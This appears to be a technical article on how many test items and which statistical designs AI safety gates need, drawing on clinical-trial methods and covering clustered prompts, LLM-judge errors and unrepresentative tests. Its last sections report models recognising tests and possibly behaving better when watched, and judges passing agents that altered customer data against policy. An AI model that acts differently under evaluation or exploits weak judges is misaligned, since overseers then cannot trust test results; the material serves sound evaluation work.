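When a limit is so low that testers cannot run enough items, they can look for a procedure that gets more information from each trial. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would make 90% of unsafe models fail, but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

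These percentages are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the actual values on reference models, including one known to have the dangerous capability. The whole campaign also counts as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt is based on the last answer and so the prompts are not independent tests.

Developers with access to a model's internal probabilities can also make a rare failure artificially common, measure its rate, and use the result to calculate the rate in the real model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this method. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, and safety training changes those probabilities. ALE reverses the change and exaggerates the reversal until the unwanted behaviour is frequent.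 It then estimates the failure rate of this altered model from about 1,000 labelled outputs, and uses the token probabilities of the failed outputs to calculate how quickly the rate falls as the probabilities return to those of the trained model.

In one example, a model had to compare two secret codes without revealing anything through how long the comparison took. A sample of about 2,000 outputs from the trained model typically contained no failures, while 1,024 outputs from an amplified version contained 124. In 37 of 41 test cases, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. ALE estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

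ALE assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes along a nearly straight line. Its estimate was wrong by more than a factor of three in four of the 41 cases. It measures how often a known type of failure occurs on given prompts, so it cannot identify other prompts that would cause failures. A developer could use it to reject a model whose estimated rate is far above the limit before running a full test, but an estimate just below the limit would not justify a pass.

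## How many items a pass-all suite needs

A good model can fail any evaluation by chance, and under a pass-all rule it is rejected if it fails even one. The FDA gives the example of a trial with two independent endpoints and 80% power on each. The chance of success on both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a drug that works on both endpoints still fails 36% of the time. The FDA advises a larger sample, with about 90% power on each endpoint, to raise the chance of success on both to at least 80%.

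The probability of success on every endpoint, or of passing all k evaluations in a gate, is the joint power.

### How much power each evaluation needs

If the evaluations are independent, their joint power is the product of their separate powers. With k equally powerful evaluations and a target joint power of 1 − β, each therefore needs a power of (1 − β)^(1/k). The table uses a target of 80%.

| Evaluations | Joint power if each test has 80% | Power each test needs if independent | Power each test needs under any dependence |
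|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 95.6% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% | 98% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.9% | 99% |

The last column comes from a bound that does not assume independence. Let βᵢ be the probability that a good model fails evaluation i. The probability that it fails at least one evaluation cannot exceed the sum of these, so

joint power ≥ 1 − (β₁ + … + βₖ).

If each βᵢ is at most β/k, the sum is at most β and joint power is at least 1 − β. This is the Bonferroni argument applied to false rejections instead of false passes, and Spotify's rule for guardrail metrics divides β in the same way. For 80% joint power across five evaluations, dropping the assumption of independence raises the power needed on each only slightly, from 95.6% to 96%.

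According to *Power and sample size for clinical trials* (2005), the joint power of an intersection-union test also has an upper bound, which is the lowest power among its component tests. With two tests at 80% power each, joint power therefore lies between 60% and 80%, whatever the dependence between them. The article also warns that investigators who calculate a sample size for each endpoint and take the largest often end up with too few patients, especially when the drug has similar effects on all the endpoints.

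### The five evaluations in the running example

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.1% on each of the five evaluations, a tenth of the limit. It has a 74% chance of passing a 299-item test that allows no failures, and a 22% chance (0.74⁵) of passing all five. The gate would therefore stop a model that is well within every limit in almost four out of five attempts. To have an 80% chance of passing all five, a model would need a failure rate of about 0.015% on each, or one failure in 6,700 items.

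Adding items without changing the rule would make this worse, because a good model is more likely to fail a longer test that allows no failures. Extra items increase power only if the developer also allows more failures. The table shows the result for the tests at the 5% level.

| Failures allowed per evaluation | Items per evaluation | Items in all | Joint power at a true rate of 0.1% | Joint power at a true rate of 0.5% |
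|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,495 | 22% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,365 | 65% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 88% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 773 | 3,865 | 96% | 2% |
| 23 | 3,254 | 16,270 | over 99.9% | 80% |

If each of the five evaluations has 628 items and allows two failures, joint power is about 88% for a model with a 0.1% failure rate. This suite needs 3,140 items in total, about twice as many as the shortest valid suite. The evaluations can differ in length and in the number of failures they allow. If one has 473 items and allows one failure, the total falls to 2,985 items and joint power falls to 83%. The worst-case chance of a false pass is 5% in every row.

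The joint power of 88% does not depend much on independence either. A model with a 0.1% failure rate fails each 628-item evaluation 2.6% of the time, so the joint power is at least 87% by the general bound. It cannot be more than 97.4%, the power of a single test.

The result depends on the assumed failure rate. If the true rate is 0.2% on every evaluation, the model passes the same suite only 49% of the time, and at 0.3% only 18% of the time. A developer who is unsure whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.2% should plan for the higher figure.

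If a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it passes all five 628-item evaluations less than 1% of the time. With about 1,940 items, each evaluation has at least 80% power, but the model passes all five only 37% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 3,254 items per evaluation, with up to 23 failures allowed in each, or 16,270 items in all. Bhardwaj estimates that one run of an AI agent costs $5 to $15. At one run per item, the 3,140-item suite would cost between $16,000 and $47,000, and the 16,270-item suite between $81,000 and $244,000.

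A longer suite is more expensive, but it is the only remedy that doesn't change what a pass means. Dickson and colleagues call the properties of trials with co-primary endpoints "punitive". They suggest looser tests, and also that regulators could count such a trial as more informative than an ordinary one and relax the usual two-trial requirement. A developer whose items are short prompts needs these concessions less than a company studying a rare disease, because adding prompts is easier than recruiting patients.

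#### More evaluations

The total number of items grows slightly faster than the number of evaluations, because each added evaluation needs its own items and raises the power the others need. For a true rate of 0.1% and tests of equal length, the shortest suites that reach 80% joint power are as follows.

| Evaluations | Failures allowed in each | Items in each | Items in all | Joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
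| 1 | 1 | 473 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 1 | 473 | 946 | 84% |
| 5 | 2 | 628 | 3,140 | 88% |
| 10 | 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 92% |
| 20 | 3 | 773 | 15,460 | 85% |

The joint power moves up and down because the number of permitted failures must be a whole number. Ten evaluations that each allow two failures would have a joint power of 77%, just short of the target.

Adding an evaluation that the model never fails makes the suite longer without reducing its power. A developer can therefore add a check on some unlikely behaviour, and the only drawback is 299 more items, as long as the model's failure rate on that check is close to zero.

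### Where extra items help most

The number of items an evaluation needs depends mainly on the margin between the model's true failure rate and the limit. When a test allows more than a few failures, the number is approximately

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p(1 − p))]² / (p₀ − p)²,

where z_α and z_β are the normal quantiles for the test's level and power. The margin is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of items. The next table gives the length of one evaluation with a 1% limit when the test needs 95.6% power, as each of five independent tests does. The last row uses the approximation and the others are exact.

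| True failure rate | Margin below the limit, in percentage points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 628 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 3,254 |
| 0.8% | 0.2 | about 25,000 |

Suppose the model's failure rate is 0.5% on the deception evaluation and 0.1% on the other four. With 628 items in each evaluation, the model passes the other four together 90% of the time but the deception evaluation only 39% of the time, so the joint power is 35%. Adding 145 items to each of the four easy evaluations (580 in total) and allowing a third failure in each raises joint power to 38%. Instead adding 554 items to the deception evaluation and allowing six failures there raises it to 56%.

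Joint power is the product of the individual tests' powers, so raising one test's power by some percentage raises joint power by the same percentage. Adding items can more than double the power of a test that starts at 39%, but it can raise a power of 97% by at most about 3%.

To reach 80% in this example, the developer can keep 628 items in each of the four easy evaluations and use 2,426 for deception, allowing up to 16 failures. The total is 4,938 items. If all five evaluations had to be the same length, each would need 1,941 items, for a total of 9,705.

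A stricter limit has a similar effect. Suppose the weapons limit is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the model's failure rate is 0.01% on weapons and 0.1% on everything else. A weapons test that allows two failures then needs 6,294 items. If the other four tests have 628 items each, the joint power is still about 88%, but the suite needs 8,806 items in total, 71% of them in the weapons test.

#### Planning without knowing the failure rates

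All these designs assume failure rates that the developer does not know before testing. The developer can estimate them from an earlier version of the model or from a pilot sample. But a pilot of 100 items will usually contain no failures whether the true rate is 0.1% or 0.5%, so the developer can use it only to identify evaluations that the model fails often. The pilot items can count towards the gate only if the test accounts for analysing the data more than once. Otherwise, the pilot must use separate items.

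The developer also cannot add items to an evaluation the model has just failed, because that amounts to a second attempt. A sequential test, such as Wald's, avoids this problem. Under Wald's test, a model with a 0.1% failure rate needs about 2,230 items on average to pass all five evaluations. Testing continues longest on the evaluations where failures happen to occur, so the developer doesn't have to predict which evaluations will need extra items.

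Testers can also use fewer items on bad models by running the evaluations one after another and stopping once a model definitively fails one. The remaining evaluations cannot change the decision, so stopping early does not affect either error rate. If testers suspect that deception is the weakest area, they should test it first, unless they want the other results for a different purpose.

### Correlated endpoints in clinical trials

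In many trials, patients who improve on one endpoint tend to improve on the other, which raises joint power. The size of the increase depends on the sampling correlation, which measures how the two test results would vary together if investigators repeated the trial many times with the same drug.

Let Zᵢ be the test statistic for endpoint i, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Let ωᵢ be its expected value if the drug works as planned, and let z be the value it must exceed. If the statistics are jointly normal with correlation matrix Γ, joint power is

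P(Z₁ > z, …, Zₖ > z) = Φₖ(ω₁ − z, …, ωₖ − z; Γ),

where Φₖ is the cumulative distribution function of k normal variables with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and correlations Γ. With 80% power on an endpoint, ωᵢ − z is 0.84.

The *Overview of Two Co-Primary Endpoints Analysis* covers the case of two endpoints. It documents twoCoprimary, a software package that implements methods by Sozu and colleagues. Its example is a trial with two equally large groups, in which the drug improves both endpoints by half a standard deviation. The table gives the joint power when each endpoint has 80% power, and the total number of patients needed to raise joint power to 80%. The patient numbers for correlations up to 0.8 come from the documentation, and the other figures follow from the formula.

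| Correlation between the endpoints | Joint power with 80% on each | Patients needed for 80% joint power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 166 |
| 0.3 | 66.6% | 162 |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 158 |
| 0.8 | 72.9% | 148 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 126 |

Most of the gain in joint power comes at very high correlations, and joint power is still only 75% at a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the two tests are effectively one, so requiring the second endpoint does not reduce power.

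Correlation raises joint power more when there are more endpoints, because each added endpoint lowers the joint power that independent endpoints would have. If each of five endpoints has 80% power, joint power is 33% when they are independent and 51% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. This is still well below the 80% power of a single endpoint, so correlation makes up only part of the loss from adding endpoints.

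#### How many patients correlation saves

Kolampally and Kohl (2017), in *Sample Size Calculation for Clinical Trials with Multiple Primary Endpoints*, calculate the sample size for a trial of the Alzheimer's drug donepezil. The drug had to improve both patients' scores on a test of cognition and a clinician's overall impression of them. The expected effects were 0.47 and 0.48 standard deviations. For 80% joint power at a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, the trial needs 92 patients per group if the endpoints are uncorrelated, 90 at a correlation of 0.3, 87 at 0.5 and 82 at 0.8. A trial using only the cognition test would need 72 per group.

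*Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* (Huang, Hung and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar saving for an Alzheimer's trial with 90% joint power. The number of patients needed per group falls from 116 to 107 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.8.

Yes-or-no results behave in much the same way. Zuoshun Zhang, in *Sample Size Calculation in Clinical Trials with Binary Co-primary Endpoints*, considers a treatment that raises the response rate from 50% to 70% on every endpoint. A trial with one endpoint needs 188 patients in total, while a trial with two uncorrelated endpoints needs 244 and one with three needs 278. At a correlation of 0.8, the totals for two and three endpoints fall to 218 and 234. A negative correlation raises the number slightly, to 247 for two endpoints with a correlation of −0.3.

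The saving shrinks when the drug affects one endpoint much less than the others. In twoCoprimary's examples, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 cuts the sample by up to about 11% if the effects are similar and by a few per cent if they are not. A higher correlation saves nothing when one endpoint needs so many patients that the others are almost certain to succeed. A second Alzheimer's design from Kolampally and Kohl has three endpoints with effects of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.26 and correlations of 0.3. It needs 268 patients per group, while the endpoint with the smallest effect would need 233 alone.

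A trial will be too small if it is planned around a correlation that turns out not to exist. For example, 148 patients are enough at a correlation of 0.8, but joint power is only 74% with that number if the endpoints are independent. Huang and colleagues note that investigators usually have to estimate the correlation from earlier studies. A cautious alternative is to assume it is zero. *Power estimation for multiple co-primary endpoints* (2012) credits Eaton and Muirhead with a lower bound on joint power that corresponds to zero correlation. For normal test statistics, the bound holds if no correlation is negative.

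### All outcomes, any outcome or a composite

*Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of combining four outcomes, using data from a trial of the drug anifrolumab for lupus: an index of disease activity, a physician's overall assessment, a graded score of organ involvement and whether the patient had been able to cut down on steroids.

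To have 80% power, a future trial would need 365, 39, 273 or 99 patients per group, depending on which of the four outcomes it tested alone. It would need 403 if the drug had to succeed on all four, and 46 if one success were enough and each test used a quarter of the significance level. (Elsewhere, the same article gives 325 and 37.) The pass-all trial is only about 10% larger than a trial of the disease index alone, and the pass-any trial is slightly larger than a trial of the physician's assessment alone. The size of a pass-all trial therefore depends largely on the hardest outcome, and the size of a pass-any trial largely on the easiest.

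The third option was a composite that counts a patient as a responder only if they meet a threshold on each of the four outcomes. It needs 135 patients per group with a standard analysis and 50 with a statistical model that also uses how far each patient was from the thresholds. These figures are for 88% power, so they aren't directly comparable with the 403 and 46. McMenamin and colleagues also compared all three designs at 80% power, using assumed effects expressed in standard deviations.

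| Effects on the four outcomes | Correlation | Patients per group, all must succeed | Patients per group, one is enough | Patients per group, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 on each | 0 | 1,766 | 591 | 1,031 |
| 0.12 on each | 0.8 | 1,439 | 1,117 | 589 |
| 0.12, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 | 0 | 1,772 | 61 | 81 |
| 0.12, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 | 0.8 | 1,625 | 74 | 58 |

Correlation between outcomes helps the pass-all design and the composite but hurts the pass-any design, whose advantage is giving the drug several separate chances to succeed. When the effects are equal and the correlation is 0.8, the pass-any trial needs almost twice as many patients as it does with uncorrelated outcomes.

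The pass-any rule does not always allow a much smaller sample, because its tests need a correction for multiple testing. For two endpoints with an effect of half a standard deviation, *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* gives 78 patients per group if success on either endpoint is enough and 83 if both must succeed.

With unequal effects, the composite needs 81 patients per group and the pass-all design needs 1,772, because the composite detects the large effects and does not test the small ones separately. Detecting the smallest effect, 0.10, would take about 1,570 patients per group by itself, so no analysis of 81 per group could reliably show that the drug had this effect.

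### Why separate evaluations do not share the gain

The test results in these trials are correlated because investigators measure every endpoint in the same patients. If by chance one group contains many patients who were about to recover anyway, it will do well on both cognition and the clinician's impression. If investigators measured cognition in one set of patients and the clinician's impression in another, the two results would be independent, however strongly the outcomes were related within each patient.

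The evaluations in the running example are like the trial with two sets of patients. The model is fixed, so its five failure rates are fixed too, though unknown. The number of weapons failures varies only with the weapons items the testers draw and the responses the model happens to generate. Neither affects the results on the privacy items. The evaluations' results are therefore independent, and joint power is the product of the separate powers. Models that refuse to help with weapons may also tend to protect private data, but that correlation is across models and does not affect repeated tests of the same one.

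An extra evaluation also increases the sample size by a larger proportion than an extra endpoint does, because each evaluation has its own items. In the trial with effects of half a standard deviation, a second uncorrelated endpoint raises the number of patients by about a third, from 126 to 166, because the same patients serve for both. In the gate, a second evaluation doubles the number of items from 473 to 946.

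#### Sharing items between evaluations

Testers can bring back some correlation by scoring the same items for more than one behaviour. Suppose two evaluations have n₁ and n₂ items, of which m are the same, and ρ is the correlation between the two results on a single shared item. Only the shared items contribute to the covariance, so the correlation between the two failure counts is

mρ / √(n₁n₂).

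If the two evaluations share no items, this correlation is zero. If they are the same length and share half their items, it is ρ/2. If they share all their items, it is ρ. twoCoprimary's *Two Binary Co-Primary Endpoints (Exact Methods)* gives the same relationship for patients who each supply two yes-or-no results.

Suppose the testers run 299 conversations, score each one for all five behaviours and allow no failures. The model passes the gate if no conversation contains any failure. If u is the share of all conversations in which it would commit at least one, the joint power is

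(1 − u)²⁹⁹.

Suppose a model has a failure rate of 0.1% on each of the five behaviours. If its failures never occur in the same conversation, u is 0.5% and joint power is 22%, the same as with five separate evaluations. If they always occur together, u is 0.1% and joint power is 74%. If half of each behaviour's failures occur in conversations where the model fails in all five ways, and the rest occur alone, the correlation between any two behaviours is about 0.5, u is 0.3% and joint power is 41%.

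Even with no correlation, the testers now need 299 conversations instead of 1,495 separate items. If they allow two failures per behaviour, they need 628 instead of 3,140, for a joint power of at least 87%. Reusing transcripts therefore reduces the number of items needed in an AI gate far more than correlation does. But the smaller number is enough only if every conversation gives the model a realistic opportunity for every behaviour. If only one conversation in ten involves private data, a leak rate of 1% over all conversations corresponds to 10% over those where a leak was possible.

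Results can also be correlated when the evaluations use separate items. If testers run all five evaluations in one session, a wrong setting can affect them all, and another session might not repeat the mistake. Using one grader for everything has a similar effect if the grader's strictness varies between rounds of testing. These shared causes raise or lower several results together, but they also change the failure rate that each evaluation measures, so they are not a reliable way to increase power.

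#### A cap on correlation when failures are rare

Even on shared items, results can be strongly correlated only if the two failure rates are similar. Let p₁ be the lower rate, p₂ the higher one and φ the probability that the model fails in both ways on the same item. The correlation is

ρ = (φ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The model cannot fail in both ways more often than it fails in the rarer way, so φ is at most p₁. Substituting p₁ for φ gives the largest possible correlation:

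ρ_max = √[p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))].

Homma, in *Sample Size and Power Calculation for Two Co-Primary Endpoints*, attributes this bound to a 1988 paper by Prentice. For failure rates of 0.1% on weapons and 1% on privacy, the maximum correlation is about 0.31, because even if every weapons failure came with a privacy failure, nine out of ten privacy failures would occur without a weapons failure. Rates of 0.1% and 0.5% allow a correlation of up to 0.45, while rates of 0.01% and 1% allow only 0.10. The bound is less restrictive in a typical clinical trial, where responses are common. If 60% of patients respond on one endpoint and 70% on the other, the correlation can be as high as 0.80.

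When failures are rare, their correlation also can't be far below zero. It is lowest when the two kinds of failure never coincide, so that φ is zero. For rates of 0.1% and 1%, that minimum is −0.003. A developer who scores shared transcripts for rare failures and plans the suite as if the results were independent can therefore overestimate the suite's joint power only very slightly. The developer will underestimate it if the failures tend to occur together.

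## Items that are not independent and judges that err

The item counts so far are based on the assumptions that each item is an independent draw and that the grader scores it correctly. Both assumptions often fail, because test writers produce many items from one template and the grader is usually another language model (an LLM judge), which makes mistakes.

### Items from the same template

Suppose testers write 30 requests for weapons help and word each one in ten ways, making 300 items. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less evidence than a new request would. Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster, and the correlation between the results of two items in the same cluster is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ.

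If the clusters have m items each, the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor known as the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by this factor. For ρ = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. In the second case, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of items. Even a weak correlation matters in a large cluster, because each item is correlated with many others.

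It is tempting to put the effective sample size into the formula for the exact bound. Kaur advises against this, because the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to a whole number of independent trials and the effective sample size is usually a fraction. The design effect also corrects only the variance, while a test that allows no failures depends on the probability of seeing none. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. The probability that a cluster of m items has no failures is then the product of

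(b + i) / (a + b + i) for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1,

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The table applies both methods to a model with a failure rate of exactly 1%, with ρ = 0.1 and no failures allowed.

| Items per cluster | Passes 300 items, reduced count | Passes 300 items, beta-binomial | Items for a 5% test, reduced count | Items for a 5% test, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 299 | 299 |
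| 10 | 20% | 12% | 570 | 430 |
| 25 | 41% | 23% | 1,025 | 625 |

Clustering raises the chance of a false pass under both methods, but the reduced count exaggerates the effect and would lead the developer to run hundreds of unnecessary items. The beta-binomial model also assumes a particular pattern of variation in failure rates between clusters. If the AI model instead fails 11% of the time on one cluster in eleven and never on the rest, the correlation is still about 0.1, but the AI model passes the test with clusters of ten 14% of the time, compared with 12% under the beta-binomial model.

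Testers cannot estimate ρ from a run without failures, because there are no failures to check for clustering. They have to estimate it from earlier models or assume a value. They can avoid needing ρ by using each template once, which takes 299 templates. If new templates are hard to write and rewordings are easy, 43 templates with ten versions each give the same protection, provided that ρ is no higher than 0.1.

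### Rates per prompt and per response

Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Chandrahas cites a calculation by Miller (2024) that standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported once they account for clustering. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of nine, so 900 responses would provide as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic tested it on 328 prompts and reported that in four cases it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response,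 to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. Anthropic also reported that one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of the samples.

The rate per response is the chance that a user who asks once gets a failure, and the rate per prompt is the chance that a user who asks five times gets at least one. If a model fails independently on 0.3% of responses, it fails at least once in five on 1.5% of prompts, so it meets a 1% limit on the rate per response but exceeds the same limit on the rate per prompt. A developer setting a limit has to choose which rate it applies to. Kaur examined nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the results were correlated.

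### Two kinds of judge error

A judge can flag a safe output or miss an unsafe one. Let f be the share of safe outputs that it flags and t the share of unsafe outputs that it catches. If the model's true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

f + (t − f)p

of all outputs.

Suppose the judge catches every failure but also flags 0.5% of safe outputs. A model that never fails then has a 0.995²⁹⁹, or 22%, chance of getting through 299 items without a flag, and a 0.06% chance of passing all five evaluations in the running example. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would have the same chances under a judge that makes no errors.

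Missed failures have the opposite effect. If the judge never flags a safe output but catches only 80% of failures, it flags 0.8% of the outputs of a model at the 1% limit. That model passes the 299-item test 9% of the time instead of 5%. To bring the pass rate back to 5%, the test needs 373 items.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test on this relationship. They replace the limit p₀ with f + (t − f)p₀ and compare the share of flagged outputs with the new limit. For example, if testers know that f is 0.5% and t is 100%, a limit of 1% becomes 1.495%. They can then run 610 items and allow up to four flags, and a model that never fails passes 81% of the time. If the testers have overestimated f, the new limit is too high. With a judge that never flags a safe output, the gate would limit the model's failure rate only to 1.495%, instead of 1%.

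Testers usually have to estimate f and t from outputs that humans have also labelled. Feng and colleagues lower the passing threshold to allow for the uncertainty in both estimates and prove that the test then keeps its significance level. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same relationship to correct a published score by subtracting f from the flagged share and dividing by t − f. They also widen the confidence interval to reflect the limited number of human labels.

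These methods save little human work when the limit is 1%. With f at 0.5% and t at 80%, the judge flags 0.5% of outputs from a perfect model and 1.295% from a model at the limit, so an error of a few tenths of a percentage point in f can change the decision. By the formula of Feng and colleagues, humans would have to label roughly 480 safe outputs to give a perfect model an 80% chance of passing, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of items. If humans instead labeled all 299 items of the original test, a perfect model would be certain to pass.

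Judges vary widely in both kinds of error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority view of human labellers on 596 outputs. The second column of the table comes from that comparison, and the third is calculated from other figures in the paper. The last two columns apply these error rates to a 299-item test in which a single flag means failure.

| Judge | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs flagged | Perfect model passes | Model at the 1% limit passes |
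|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | almost never | almost never |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | almost never | almost never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 6% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 16% | 14% |

With the last judge, the test barely distinguishes a perfect model from one at the limit. The first judge looks useless too, but humans can correct its false alarms by checking everything it flags. Only its misses then remain, and 307 items are enough for a 5% test. For a safe model, the humans would have about 50 outputs to check. The last judge's errors are much harder to repair, because it misses 94% of failures and a review of flagged outputs cannot recover them.

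### One judge for all the evaluations

Berger's proof that a pass-all gate keeps its 5% level holds even when one judge scores every evaluation, but only if each test is valid on its own. If the judge catches only 80% of failures on the one evaluation the model should fail, the gate's worst-case false-pass rate rises to 9%, however accurately the judge scores the other four.

A shared judge raises the chance of a false pass more when a model breaches several limits. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of being unable to recognise the kind of failure a model produces, perhaps because it reads that form of harmful content badly, but otherwise makes no errors. The table shows the chance of a false pass with 299 items per evaluation.

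| Limits breached | One judge for all five evaluations | Five judges with independent blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.006% |

A model at the limit on all five evaluations has about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing with a perfect judge, but a 10% chance with one imperfect judge, because a single blind spot makes that judge miss all five breaches.

Separate judges are unlikely to err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the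 time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker open-weight models to a group of leading ones increased the independent information, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

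Neither experiment measured how often judges miss the same unsafe output. Similar correlations between their misses would weaken the common safeguard of counting an output as a failure if any of three judges flags it. If each judge independently misses 20% of unsafe outputs, all three miss only 0.8% of them. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, all three miss about 10% under the beta-binomial model.

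### How much evaluators disagree

The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the same instructions and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The measured failure rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although its responses were the same each time. The range for GPT-4.1 was 2.1 percentage points, which is still twice the limit in the running example. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which version was most accurate.

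The effect also depended on the subject. Across the 12 versions, the failure rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright and 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons, but did not vary for harassment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Testers who use one judge for five evaluations therefore need to measure its error rates on each.

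Two judges can agree on most responses and still disagree about many of the unsafe ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on 95.2% of responses but had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that each judge called about 8% of the responses unsafe, and that the other judge disagreed with roughly three in ten of those labels. One of the judges agreed more closely with a human labeller than with the other judge, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses.

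Judges do worse when the outputs come from deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,442 such outputs and finds the judges only slightly better than chance on average. The judges tended to overstate the success of the attacks, which would mean more false rejections in a gate.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 customer-service cases for an airline and a shop. An LLM judge that read the transcripts twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of cases. Human labellers confirmed that in 11 cases the agent had changed a customer's data against policy. The judge passed at least ten of these, apparently because the conversations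 went smoothly, and a stronger judge passed six.

A simple program caught all 11 by checking whether the database had changed when it should not have. When a failure leaves this kind of trace, testers can avoid using an LLM judge. However, testers had to specify in advance whether each case called for a change, which is possible in a test but often not in real use.

### Test prompts unlike real use

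A test measures the failure rate only on the kinds of items it includes. Suppose the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 5% of real use, and the model fails on all such requests. The model can pass every test item, however many there are, and still fail on 5% of real requests. Adding more items of the kinds already included makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the failure rate in real use.

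Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity was about 0.18 between two benchmark prompts and about 0.06 between a benchmark prompt and a real query. Some difference is expected because most users do not ask for anything harmful. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from people trying to misuse a model, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

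### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use. Recent models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use.

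The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and other work in which adding or removing such remarks has little effect on open-weight models' answers. Anthropic reported only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It did not say how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

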